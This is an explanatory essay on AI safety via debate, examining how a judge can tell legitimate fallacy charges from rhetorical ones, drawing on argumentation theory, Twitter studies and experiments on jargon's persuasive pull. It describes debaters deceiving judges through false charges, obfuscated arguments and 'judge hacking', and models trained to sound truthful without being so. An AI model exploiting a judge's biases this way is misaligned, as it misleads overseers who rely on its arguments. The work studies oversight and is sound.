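# Fallacy charges in AI debate: how a judge can tell a sound charge from a rhetorical one

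## Debate as a way to supervise AI, and what the judge must decide

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and picks the winner. The verdict can serve as an answer to the question or as a reward during training, so that the systems learn to argue in whatever way wins. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method, and researchers have since tried it with human debaters, with language models, and in training runs.

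Because the judge decides who wins, a debater can win either by exposing a real flaw in the other side's reasoning or by convincing the judge that sound reasoning is flawed. Calling an argument a fallacy can do either, and a judge who does not know the subject can find it hard to tell which is happening.

### Why the supervisor needs help

Much of the training of chat assistants uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the first model towards outputs with high predicted ratings. This works as long as people can tell a good output from a bad one.

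Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how far that condition holds. A person can label a photograph, so a model can copy the person. Few people could steer an oddly built robot through a backflip, but anyone can see whether it did one. In a third kind of task, an answer can have a flaw too subtle for a person to notice, even with an explanation attached. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, point out that in this third case, RLHF trains models to sound truthful without checking that they are.

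*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a realistic case. An AI agent receives some data and a broad question from the quantitative social sciences, and produces a research paper and the code behind it. The agent has to make many choices, most of them defensible. It also has to follow rules that aren't in its instructions, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then building the paper around the most surprising one. If the agent breaks that rule, the finished paper may not show it. Even an expert would find it very hard to judge the whole output directly, and an expert's instincts about where to look may not help much. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) observes that these systems solve expert-level problems and still fail in unintuitive ways.

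The obvious approach is to have a second AI system look for the flaws. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language account of the proposal, compares this to expert witnesses arguing before a jury. The jurors could not have done the analysis, but they may be able to tell which expert has the better argument. The second system's objection can be wrong, though, and so can the reply to it. Debate handles this by continuing the exchange until it reaches a point small enough for the judge to check.

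### How a debate runs

In the form that most experiments use, a debate has five steps.

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. The experimenter assigns each debater one of two answers to defend. One answer is right and the other is wrong.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, in support of their own answer and against the other.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater wins.
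5. The winner receives the reward, at the loser's expense.

The 2018 proposal differs at the second step, where the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Irving and colleagues liked this because the rules then do not require anyone to fool the judge. For their experiments, though, they made one debater honest and the other a liar, so that a win for the honest side would be evidence that honesty is an advantage in debate.

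Other details vary between studies. Michael and colleagues had the debaters write their opening statements at the same time, and let the judge ask questions between rounds and decide when to stop. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues gave each debater three turns of at most 100 words.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the exchange with a question about where to go on vacation. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali, which is warmer and sounds better. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each statement changes what a sensible judge would think, and the debate ends when neither side expects to change the judge's mind again.

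The debaters in this exchange follow a single line of dispute rather than listing all the merits of Alaska and Bali. A debater who abandons that line, as Alice would by suddenly proposing Hawaii, should lose. Irving and colleagues add a rule that exposing one flaw in the opponent's case is enough to win, even if the opponent offered several arguments. A single accusation can therefore settle the debate, which would otherwise have to cover every argument anyone raised. They see a difficulty when a case rests on many weak pieces of evidence, and suggest that debaters state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak one only if its defender overstated it.

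### Why the truth is supposed to win

The proposal assumes that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which Irving and colleagues state as their central claim. They present it as an empirical matter that could hold in some settings but not others.

One reason to believe it is that a liar has to support one lie with more lies. Irving and colleagues imagine two debaters who can see a photograph that the judge cannot. Alice truthfully says that it shows a cat, and points to a spot that is the cat's green eye. Bob has claimed that the animal is a dog, so he has to explain the green, and calls it a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would leave green at the top or bottom of the small rectangle around the spot. Bob now has to invent something else that fits everything already said, while Alice can keep describing the picture.

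An argument from Li and colleagues can be put into numbers to show how Bob can refute Alice's lie without reading every paper in a field. Suppose a claim counts as true if a majority of the field's published papers are correct and support it, and Alice lists two thirds of the papers as doing so. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers do, so her list misdescribes at least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 of all the papers. A paper picked at random from the list therefore has at least a (1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4 chance of being misdescribed. If Bob makes ten such picks, the chance that he finds no misdescribed paper is at most about 6 per cent.

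The assumption can fail in the same example. If Alice claims that 50 of 99 papers support the point, a single bad paper overturns the majority, and Bob may have to check all 50 to find it. Li and colleagues therefore let Bob object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case Alice loses. They designed the rule to address the older problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater can build a case that the opponent cannot efficiently refute.

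Even if Bob finds the flaw, exposing it helps only if the judge recognises it, as Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. It is just as important that the judge doesn't see flaws where there are none, because a liar could then easily "refute" the truth. OpenAI conceded in 2018 that humans might be poor judges, and later experiments give some reason to take that worry seriously.

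### Consultancy, and the two uses of a verdict

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, a comparison without an opponent, to test whether the opponent in a debate adds anything. A single expert, the consultant, argues for one answer, and the judge can ask questions before deciding. The experimenter assigns the answer at random, so the consultant defends the wrong one half the time. Michael and colleagues also doubled the consultant's length allowance so that each round would contain as much argument as a round of debate.

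They meant consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, with a model that sets out to mislead in half of all cases, which arguably makes it too easy for debate to beat. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, prefer open consultancy, in which the model defends an answer it produced itself. In both versions, no rival is present to call the consultant's argument a fallacy, so the judge hears neither good objections nor bad ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in effect judging a consultancy.

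In that everyday case, a wrong verdict means one wrong answer is accepted. In training, a verdict also shapes how the model will argue from then on. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of debate that Google DeepMind used to train a model on mathematics problems. The model writes a solution as Alice, then a critique as Bob. A weaker model, which stays fixed throughout training, votes eight times on whether Alice should win. If six votes go to Alice, her reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25. The training algorithm makes whatever earned a high reward more likely next time, and the process repeats.

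Random mistakes by the judge do limited harm in training, since they tend to cancel out over many debates. Systematic mistakes do more harm, because if a judge reliably favours a certain kind of move, training will teach models to use it more often. Carro and colleagues call it judge hacking when a model wins by exploiting the judge's biases. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes the related argument that when AI systems do research, optimisation concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

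Two further features of the 2018 design spread the effect of a bad verdict. First, to save human time, Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates. If the human judges have a blind spot, that model may well learn it. Second, the system can answer without a debate once training is over, so the user gets an answer from a system shaped by the verdicts, with no opponent to object.

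### When a debater calls the argument a fallacy

In an invented debate, Alice has to argue that a new water filter reduced stomach illness in a town. She says, "Cases fell by half in the three months after the filter was switched on. In the district still on the old supply, they did not fall. So the filter reduced the illness." Bob replies, "This is a textbook case of *post hoc ergo propter hoc*. Temporal covariance leaves the causal structure epistemically underdetermined." The judge, who is not an epidemiologist, has to decide how much weight to give Bob's objection.

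The Latin means "after this, therefore because of this", and it names the mistake of inferring a cause from sequence alone. Alice did not make that mistake, because she used the comparison with the other district to address explanations such as a change of season, which would have affected both districts. Her argument is not a proof, since the districts could differ in some other way, but Bob did not raise that. If Alice had left out her second sentence, she would have shown only that the illness fell after the filter went on, and the same reply from Bob would have been correct.

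A fallacy, then, is a defective argument that resembles a good argument of the same kind. *Fallacies*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has a similar working definition, "an argument that seems to be better than it really is." This resemblance makes the judge's job hard, as the two versions of Alice's argument differ by one sentence.

A fallacy charge is a debater's claim that the opponent's argument commits a fallacy, whether or not the debater names the type. The charge can itself be false. Roughly, it is legitimate if it addresses the argument the opponent actually made and finds a real defect in it. Elasky and colleagues distinguish between a judge who treats a critic's words as a claim to verify and one who treats them as testimony to summarise. To verify Bob's charge, the judge goes back to what Alice said and looks for the comparison.

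Here, jargon means technical or scientific-sounding wording that adds no evidence or reasoning to the point it expresses. Bob's second sentence is an example. In plain English, it means "one thing following another does not show that the first caused the second", which the Latin had already covered. Technical terms are not always jargon. If Bob had said that age was a confounder, because the district on the old supply had far more small children, he would have given the judge a reason to weigh.

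Alice's argument is either sound or fallacious, and the judge either accepts Bob's charge or rejects it. If the charge settles the debate, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Judge accepts the charge | Judge rejects the charge |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice's argument is sound** | Error: Bob wins with a false accusation | Correct: Alice wins with a sound argument |
| **Alice's argument is fallacious** | Correct: Bob wins by exposing a real flaw | Error: Alice wins with a bad argument |

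Both errors reward the wrong debater. In the bottom right, training teaches Alice that timing alone is good enough and Bob that finding real flaws goes unrewarded. In the top left, Bob learns to make accusations regardless of what Alice said, and Alice learns that finding a comparison is wasted effort.

Elasky and colleagues argue that endorsing a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one, because the first teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while the second only withholds a reward. That seems correct for the model giving the answers. But where one debater's loss is the other's gain, as in the training setup of Kenton and colleagues, a judge who rejects Alice's right answer because of Bob's false accusation also rewards Bob for making it.

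The table scores the argument, which can be weak even when the answer is correct. The filter may have worked even if Alice offered only the timing as evidence. In that case, a judge who accepts Bob's charge is right about the argument but, if the debate ends there, wrong about the filter. That is a bad result for a decision, but it is more defensible as a training signal because it gives Alice a reason to bring the comparison next time.

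In an example with made-up numbers, Bob charges Alice with a fallacy in every debate and wins whenever the judge accepts the charge. The judge accepts 80 per cent of charges against fallacious arguments and 60 per cent of charges against sound ones, so Alice wins 20 per cent of the time with a fallacious argument and 40 per cent with a sound one. Being right therefore raises either debater's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, the gap between the judge's two acceptance rates. Real flaws take effort to find, and sometimes there are none, so a false charge that takes only a few words and wins 60 per cent of the time is attractive to Bob. If the judge became more suspicious of all charges and both rates fell by 20 points, the gap would stay the same. It widens only if the judge gets better at telling which charges are true.

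## What a fallacy charge claims, and how people use it

A judge needs to know what a fallacy charge has to establish in order to tell true charges from false ones. Philosophers who study argument have worked on this for decades, though with people in mind rather than AI systems. They largely agree that naming a fallacy does not show that an argument commits it, but they disagree about whether the names are worth keeping.

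### What the accuser owes

Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher, treated a fallacy as a serious misuse of an argumentation scheme, meaning a recurring pattern of everyday reasoning such as relying on an expert. The pattern is often fine. Hundleby (2010) explains in *The Authority of the Fallacies Approach to Argument Evaluation* that, on this view, an argument becomes fallacious when the arguer does not meet the burden of proof that comes with the pattern. For example, someone who relies on an expert should be able to say why that person counts as an expert on the question.

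Walton held that anyone who accuses an arguer of a fallacy must back the charge with evidence that suits the accusation, as Gascón (2025) notes in *Acusaciones de falacias en Twitter*, a study of how people accuse each other of fallacies online. Walton required this because he considered the accusation serious. In his account, which Gascón quotes in *El problema de las falacias*, a fallacy is a deep error or a deceptive tactic, and exposing it destroys the argument unless the arguer corrects or withdraws the move.

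It is less clear who has to speak next. Hundleby finds two answers in Walton's work. In one place Walton puts the burden back on the original arguer, and in another he lets either side take it up. If Bob alleges that Alice begged the question, meaning that her premise already assumes her conclusion, he can show where it does or ask her to show that it doesn't. Hundleby suspects that in ordinary life the person with more social status usually decides which of the two has to make the case.

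In an AI debate, the judge decides whether a debater who alleges a fallacy must first give a reason. This matters when turns are as short as the 100 words that Carro and colleagues allowed. If Bob can say "begging the question" without explaining why, Alice may spend most of a turn defending herself, and the judge hears less of her case. Making Bob give his reason first removes that advantage.

Ralph Johnson and J. Anthony Blair, two founders of the modern study of everyday argument, asked accusers for more modesty than Walton did. Gascón reports that they described a charge as a first probe for a possible weakness. Even a justified charge does not show that the argument is beyond repair or that the conclusion is false. If Alice had mentioned only the timing of the water filter, she could answer a fair complaint by producing the figures from the other district, but a judge who treated the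 charge as decisive would never hear them.

Pragma-dialectics, a theory that Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed in Amsterdam, defines fallacies by the rules of discussion instead of by patterns of argument. It has ten rules for how two people should settle a disagreement on its merits, and any move by either side that breaks a rule is a fallacy. The current list, in *The Pragma-Dialectical Approach to the Fallacies Revisited* (van Eemeren and Garssen, 2023), covers much more than logic. For instance, one rule forbids stopping the other side from speaking, and another forbids treating something as agreed when it isn't.

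The rules bind both sides, so a fallacy charge can itself be a fallacy. An accuser may attack only a position the opponent actually put forward, and may not invent unstated premises for the opponent. If the charge counts as a claim in its own right, which seems fair, the accuser must defend it when asked. The rules also forbid unclear or confusingly ambiguous wording, and Bob's remark about causal structure being "epistemically underdetermined" probably breaks that rule.

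These views suggest four conditions for a legitimate charge. The table below pairs each condition with the misuse that violates it, with examples from the filter debate. In that debate, Alice argued that illness fell after the filter went on and did not fall in a district without one.

| A legitimate charge... | Misuse | What Bob might say |
|---|---|---|
| addresses the argument the opponent made | Distorted target | "Alice thinks that whatever comes first is the cause." |
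| gives a reason that refers to that argument | Bare label | "Post hoc fallacy." |
| picks out a real defect | Wrong label | "This is an appeal to popularity." |
| claims no more than the defect shows | Treating the conclusion as false | "The districts may differ, so the filter did nothing." |

If Bob names a fallacy without explaining it, he may be right, but a judge who accepts the charge has had to find the defect without his help. A wrong label does little harm when Bob also gives a good reason. If he says "false analogy" and then explains that the other district has far more small children, the judge should ignore the label and consider that difference.

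The last misuse is especially tempting in a debate between two answers. Bob's point that the districts may differ is fair, but it isn't evidence that the filter failed. Under Irving and colleagues' rule that one exposed flaw is enough to win, a judge can easily go from "Alice's argument has a flaw" to "Bob's answer is right".

A judge can check most of this from the transcript, without knowing any epidemiology: whether Alice said what Bob attributes to her, whether he gave a reason, and whether his conclusion goes further than that reason supports. Deciding whether the alleged defect is real requires more than these checks, and critics of fallacy labels think the approach fails at this step.

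### Whether the labels are any use

Maurice Finocchiaro, a philosopher of science, argued in 1981 that most textbook fallacies are either rare in real life or not actually errors. Gascón takes up his complaint that authors get their examples by overstating what people meant. For example, "The ground is wet, so it has probably rained" is a reasonable guess from the evidence. A hostile reader can rewrite it as "If it has rained, the ground is wet; the ground is wet; therefore it has rained." This version is invalid because it claims certainty when a sprinkler could also have wet the ground. The reader introduced this error, which textbooks call affirming the consequent.

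In the same year, Gerald Massey attacked the list of fallacies itself. In *The Fallacy Guide*, Ariel quotes his description of fallacies as a miscellany, sometimes "related only by possession of a common pejorative label." David Hitchcock later added that a critic can always say the same thing without a fallacy label, and usually more clearly.

Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci turned such worries into a dilemma in 2015. As Gascón presents it, a theorist can define a fallacy so strictly that every argument fitting the definition is bad, but hardly anyone makes such arguments. Or the theorist can define it loosely enough to fit the arguments people make, but the definition then covers good arguments too.

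An argument from ignorance, for example, infers that a claim is false because nobody has found evidence for it. This is invalid as a proof, but people seldom mean it as one. If they mean that the claim is probably false, the argument's strength depends on how likely it was that someone would have found evidence if the claim were true.

Suppose investigators would have a 95 per cent chance of finding traces of child-eating satanic cults if such cults existed, and no chance if they didn't. Finding nothing then divides the odds that the cults exist by 20. Now suppose an extinct species had only a 1 per cent chance of leaving a fossil that anyone would find. Finding no fossil lowers the odds that the species existed by just 1 per cent. The figures are invented, but the cases come from Boudry and colleagues. Both arguments follow the same pattern, so a person who knows only the pattern cannot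 tell which inference to trust.

Personal attacks raise the same difficulty. Readers of a scientific paper have to trust that the researcher did not invent or hide data, so a record of fraud is a good reason to doubt the researcher's next result. If someone brought up that record, calling the objection "ad hominem" would be a poor answer.

Hundleby examined how 30 critical-thinking textbooks teach fallacies. In 24 of them she found at least three of four practices that she thinks teach students to defeat arguments. The four practices are ignoring that an argument might be repaired, using examples that are very short or lack context, making examples up, and setting exercises by what she calls the taxonomic technique. This technique treats an argument as fallacious whenever it follows a pattern that can be fallacious. In a typical exercise, students choose the right name for each of several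 arguments they already know to be bad.

Such an exercise gives no practice in deciding whether an argument is bad. A student who learned only this way could correctly label the weak version of Alice's argument and then wrongly give the strong version the same label. But Hundleby studied only the books, so the findings don't show how often students make that mistake.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, described a related danger in a 2007 blog post, *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*. Someone who knows enough biases and fallacies can find one to pin on nearly any unwelcome argument, and so never has to change their mind. When Yudkowsky told his mother that experts tend to be overconfident, he hurried to add that she should apply the point evenly, including to herself. She was delighted and said she would use it all the time. He cited the political scientists Charles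 Taber and Milton Lodge, who proposed that knowledgeable people can be more biased because they have more material for arguing against views they dislike. A language model trained on many lists of fallacies has plenty of such material too, and debate training gives it a reason to use it.

Ariel, who teaches argumentation at Tel Aviv University, defends fallacy labels. Ariel argues that if textbook examples are artificial, the textbook writers may simply not have looked for real ones. Ariel's students collect real examples from public debate, discuss them in groups and publish the results in an online guide. In the course, a fallacy label is a reason to look harder at an argument, and students may conclude that nothing is wrong with the argument.

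One of the course's examples shows why Ariel wants the context left in. The commentator Ben Shapiro argued that music needs harmony, melody and rhythm, that rap has only rhythm, and that rap is therefore not music. Someone replied on Twitter that white Americans had said the same of blues, jazz and rock and roll before taking them over. By the standard rules, the reply is a diversion, because it attacks Shapiro's cultural interests instead of his premises. Ariel thinks it still gives relevant context, since the dispute was about more than a definition. That seems right, but the reply doesn't refute Shapiro's argument, and a judge ruling on the definition would be right to say so.

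Ariel concedes that the complaints about missing context and needless combativeness are serious. The evidence for the alternative is a case study of one course. It supports the claim that fallacies can be taught with more care more strongly than it supports the claim that such teaching makes people more accurate.

Van Eemeren and Garssen have a different defence, which is to tie each charge to a broken rule. They use "argument from authority" as a neutral name and keep the Latin *argumentum ad verecundiam* for the fallacious uses, which have little in common. A speaker who says "you can take it from me" is refusing to defend a claim. One who shows off personal qualities is putting them in place of an argument, and one who cites an expert in the wrong field is misapplying a legitimate form of argument. A charge that identified the broken rule would already include most of the reason for making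 it.

This makes charges clearer without making them easy to judge. Van Eemeren and Garssen accept that the line between sound and fallacious moves can be blurry, and that the standard varies with the setting. For example, a lawyer may properly ask whether a witness is reliable, but the same question would be out of place in an academic debate. Gascón objects that once a definition includes everything that matters, applying it takes the same judgement the label was supposed to replace.

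The sceptics seem right that a label cannot settle whether an argument is bad, though the defenders have a case that it can help someone notice or explain a problem. A judge can therefore make a habit of crossing out the name of the fallacy and weighing whatever reason remains. If none remains, Bob has given the judge no grounds for ruling against Alice.

### How people make the charge on Twitter

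In *El problema de las falacias*, Gascón said that accusers seldom explain their charges, and admitted that this was an impression from watching arguments on social media. He then counted accusations in two studies. *Tweeting fallacies* (2023) covered 865 in English, and the 2025 study covered 290 in Spanish.

For the Spanish study, Gascón downloaded tweets containing the word *falacia* on a single day in November 2022 and analysed 1,450 of them with two philosophy students. After they removed repeats, jokes and tweets in other languages, 595 remained. In 243 of these, the word just meant a false statement, and in 290 the writer accused someone of a bad argument. The coders read the whole thread around each accusation and counted reasons given in later tweets, so Twitter's length limit is less likely to explain why reasons were missing.

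Of the 290 accusers, 53.4 per cent named a type of fallacy and 57.2 per cent gave a reason for the charge. Among those who gave a reason, 72.3 per cent referred to the content or context of the argument, which Gascón calls the study's most positive result. But this group makes up about 41 per cent of all the accusers. The other 59 per cent gave either no reason or only a general description of the fallacy.

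One typical bare charge amounted to "That's a fallacy and you know it." In a better one, the writer objected to the inference that the Brazilian politician Lula must be guilty because he had been in prison, pointing out that innocent people go to prison too. The writer never named a type of fallacy, but readers can see what the objection is and decide whether it works.

The three coders worked separately before comparing notes, so Gascón could measure their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.94 for whether the accuser named a type of fallacy, 0.67 for whether the accuser gave a reason, and 0.46 for whether the reason referred to the content or context. The 72.3 per cent figure is therefore less reliable than the others.

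The standard for a reason was also low, since a link to an encyclopedia entry on the fallacy counted and nobody assessed whether the reasons were good. In the English study, Gascón tried to record whether accusers picked the wrong fallacy. He dropped that question from the Spanish study because, outside a few blatant cases, the answers depended too much on the coder's judgement. So neither study establishes what share of the charges were legitimate, but both show how often an accuser offered something a reader could check.

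In the English sample, 59.2 per cent of accusers named a type of fallacy, and those who did were less likely to give a reason. Gascón guessed that people think the name is reason enough. If so, accusers are using labels in place of the explanations that make a charge worth considering.

In the Spanish sample, too, accusers gave reasons less often when they named a type of fallacy (52.9 per cent of charges) than when they did not (62.2 per cent), but a difference that large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.093). Gascón concludes that the question is open again, and doubts that language explains the difference between the studies. However, the Spanish sample was only a third as large as the English one, and its results are roughly compatible with anything from a 2-point gap in the opposite direction to a 20-point gap in the expected direction. They are therefore weak evidence against the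 English result.

Ad hominem, straw man, appeal to authority and false dilemma were the four most common types of charge in Spanish, and all four were among the five most common in English. A straw man charge, that the opponent has misrepresented somebody's position, should be among the easier ones for a debate judge to check, because the judge can look back at what that person said.

Twitter users had no judge to convince and no reward for winning, so these percentages do not predict what AI debaters would do. Training could make bare labels far more common than on Twitter or nearly eliminate them, depending on how the judge responds to them.

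### How audiences react

The experiments below test how people respond to fallacies, to labels on the author, and to distorted restatements, so they give only indirect evidence of how a fallacy charge affects an audience. A direct test, which none of them includes, would show people both sound and fallacious arguments, each with and without a charge.

The largest body of evidence comes from pragma-dialectics. Between 1996 and 2008, van Eemeren, Garssen and Bert Meuffels showed people short dialogues and asked how reasonable one of the contributions was, from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). Some contributions contained one of 24 types of fallacy. Others looked similar but broke no rule. These are some of the average scores that van Eemeren and Garssen report:

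| Type of move | Fallacious version | Reasonable counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Direct threat | 1.86 | 5.41 |
| Argument from ignorance | 2.56 | 5.56 |
| Appeal to popularity | 2.77 | 5.88 |
| Abusive personal attack | 2.91 | 5.29 |
| Slippery slope | 3.31 | 5.31 |
| "You do it too" (*tu quoque*) | 4.45 | 5.29 |

Only the *tu quoque* fallacy scored above the midpoint of 4. Repeats of some of the experiments in other countries, including Spain and Indonesia, gave consistent overall results. Ordinary people can evidently tell many fallacies from similar-looking sound moves without anyone pointing them out. When they can, a fallacy charge adds little even if it is true, and can only mislead them if it is false.

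But van Eemeren and Garssen had deliberately written clear-cut cases. In later experiments they disguised the fallacies, and people were more tolerant of them. An abusive personal attack seemed less unreasonable when it looked like a reply to someone posing as an authority, and a threat seemed more reasonable when it could pass for friendly advice. *For your own good* (van Eemeren, Garssen and Xie, 2026) repeated the experiment on threats in China and confirmed the result. A true charge could be valuable in such cases by pointing out a threat that the audience had taken for advice.

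In one study, readers found arguments more convincing when they saw no fallacy in them. Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, had people read 1,000 short arguments, choose the fallacy in each from a list of five or answer "none", and rate how convincing the argument was. Arguments in which a reader found no fallacy scored 0.9 standard deviations above that reader's average. Arguments that readers called circular came next, at only 0.11 above.

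All the arguments came from a collection of fallacies, so "none" generally meant that the reader had missed something. Readers may have found an argument convincing because they missed the flaw, or missed the flaw because they already found the argument convincing. So we can't conclude that getting a judge to see a fallacy would make the argument less convincing.

In the same experiment, Chen and colleagues had language models rewrite 200 of the arguments in more emotional terms, which produced the other 800. Readers' accuracy in identifying the fallacies fell by 14.5 per cent on a standard measure, yet they found the rewritten arguments only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing. This suggests that how well people can name a fallacy may be rather separate from how far the argument persuades them. It does not rule out a causal link between the two, because the accuracy score also fell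 when a reader noticed a problem but misnamed it.

People's beliefs about who wrote a text can also change how strictly they read it. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained fallacies. Every group read the same comments, but each person saw either no label or one of four labels saying that a human, an AI or some mixture had written them.

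Fallacious comments received an average rating of 2.40 with no label, 2.53 when labeled as AI-written, and 3.35 when labeled as human-written. Sound comments averaged 3.84 overall and scored about the same whatever the label. The human label therefore left people much less able to tell good reasoning from bad, cutting the gap in ratings from about 1.4 points to about 0.5. People also spent less time on the task when comments were labeled as written by a human, with or without AI help. Nahar and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people relied more on rules of thumb.

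Three language models rated the same comments much more consistently across the labels. The human results are mildly encouraging for debates between AI systems, because judges who know that an AI wrote both sides should be more critical. The results also show that a few words attached to an argument can change how people rate its logic. A fallacy charge might have a similar effect, but it is a different kind of label, so the effect could be larger or smaller.

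The closest experiments to a study of misused fallacy charges are on distorted restatements of an opponent's arguments. *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* (Younis, 2026) reports three, with 200 people in each. Participants read six exchanges about which of two charities deserved a donation. Speaker A gave two arguments for one charity. Speaker B then restated them accurately, distorted them, or skipped the restatement, before giving an argument for the other charity that was the same in all three versions.

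On seven-point scales, people rated B about 0.4 points less trustworthy when B distorted A's arguments than when B restated them accurately, and rated B's reply about 0.7 points less reasonable. Distorting A's arguments lowered the ratings almost as much when compared with not mentioning them. Restating them accurately had no clear benefit over not mentioning them, although the philosopher Daniel Dennett, among others, had recommended accurate restatement as a way to win people over.

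The third experiment measured how persuasive people found the speakers and which charity they would choose. The distortion made no significant difference to either. People could think less of B's conduct and still be just as willing to take B's side. Younis suggests that they sensibly separated the two judgements, since B's argument for the other charity was equally good in every version.

A debate judge usually has to say who won, which is closer to the third question than to the first two. On this evidence, a debater who misrepresents the other side might lose some of the judge's respect without losing the debate. But the reason Younis gives would not apply to a distorted fallacy charge. Speaker B had a separate argument to rely on, but if Bob's charge is against a position Alice never took, he has no argument left once the judge notices.

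The judge has to notice the distortion. In a preliminary test, 81 people compared B's restatements with what A had said, and rated the distorted ones 2.54 out of 7 for accuracy and the faithful ones 4.88. The exchange was short, and they were asked specifically about accuracy. Younis reviews earlier research in which a straw man helped the speaker who used it when the audience had little personal stake in the issue, and made no difference when the audience had a large one. A paid judge reading a long transcript on an unfamiliar subject may be more like the audience with little at stake.

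## Why technical language can pass for evidence

A judge who does not know the subject of a debate has to rely partly on how each side sounds. Technical wording can make a debater seem more credible even when it adds no support to the argument.

Technical language can pass for evidence partly because it suggests expertise. Among people, this inference is reasonable because using a field's vocabulary correctly usually takes some training. Suppose nine in ten epidemiologists but only one in ten other people would use the word "confounder" correctly. Hearing someone use it correctly then makes the odds that they are an epidemiologist nine times higher. But if both debaters are language models that can use the word equally well, hearing it from Bob is no evidence that he knows more than Alice. A judge who is used to dealing with people may still take it as a sign that he does.

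Technical wording also takes work to check. Bob can say "epistemically underdetermined" in two words, but the judge then has to find out what it means and whether it fits, and Alice has to use part of a short turn to explain why it doesn't.

Technical language can also make doubt feel like ignorance. If a human judge can't follow a debater's remark, either the remark has little content or the judge lacks the training to understand it. Judges who know they aren't experts will find the second explanation easy to believe, and may not want to ask what the remark means.

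A Latin or textbook fallacy name can have all of these effects. "*Post hoc ergo propter hoc*" makes the speaker sound trained in logic, and Alice has to explain the phrase before she can explain why it doesn't apply to her. The name can also pass for an explanation of what is wrong with an argument when it only classifies the argument. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites earlier work in which people preferred explanations that included an empty label for the thing being explained. Labels for bad reasoning may have the same appeal, but this is an inference, because the experiments on technical language have used explanations, abstracts and answers rather than fallacy charges.

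### Irrelevant neuroscience and meaningless mathematics

In the best-known of these experiments, Deena Weisberg and colleagues (2008) added irrelevant neuroscience to explanations of 18 psychological findings. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes the design. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking someone else's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, which just repeats the finding. Some versions added that brain scans linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe, which doesn't explain why anyone makes the mistake.

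The neuroscience raised ratings of the bad explanations among 81 novices and 22 students taking a neuroscience course. It did not raise ratings among 48 experts, and it lowered their ratings of good explanations.

Later results were mixed. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) ran four experiments with 385 students. In the first, adding irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings of both good and bad explanations, and brain images had no further effect. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, wrote that most attempts to replicate two influential studies of this kind had failed. In their own experiments, people found the same neuroscience persuasive when it supported what they already believed and criticised it when it didn't. Bennett and McLaughlin's meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 people found an effect among laypeople, which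 Väth and colleagues call mild.

Over 15 years of lectures, Väth and colleagues also had 887 biology and biochemistry students each rate one explanation of the curse of knowledge from −2 to 2. Adding neuroscience lowered the good explanation's average rating from 0.83 to 0.28 and hardly changed the bad one's, which went from −0.04 to 0.07. The lectures covered only one of the 18 findings, and the results varied a lot from year to year. In an online study of 430 people that used all 18, neuroscience raised ratings among the less expert and lowered them among the most expert.

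People in the online study were also poor at telling good explanations from bad ones. On a scale from −3 to 3, they gave good explanations an average of 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, although the bad ones explained nothing. Even some experienced neuroscientists gave bad explanations two or three points.

Mathematics can have a similar effect. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate the research in two published abstracts from 0 to 100. One abstract was about food sharing and the other about the job prospects of former prisoners. Eriksson randomly chose one abstract and added a sentence that announced a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and gave an equation. The sentence came from an unrelated paper on reaction times and made no sense in either abstract.

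The abstract with the equation scored 4.7 points higher on average. The advantage was 6.6 points among people with degrees in the humanities or social sciences and 13.9 among those in other fields such as education. Among people with degrees in mathematics, science or technology, it was −1.3, indistinguishable from zero. Having read more than 100 research reports did not reduce the effect. This suggests that knowing the relevant subject helps more than general familiarity with research, though Eriksson notes that the groups may have differed in other ways.

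### Jargon helps most when there is little else

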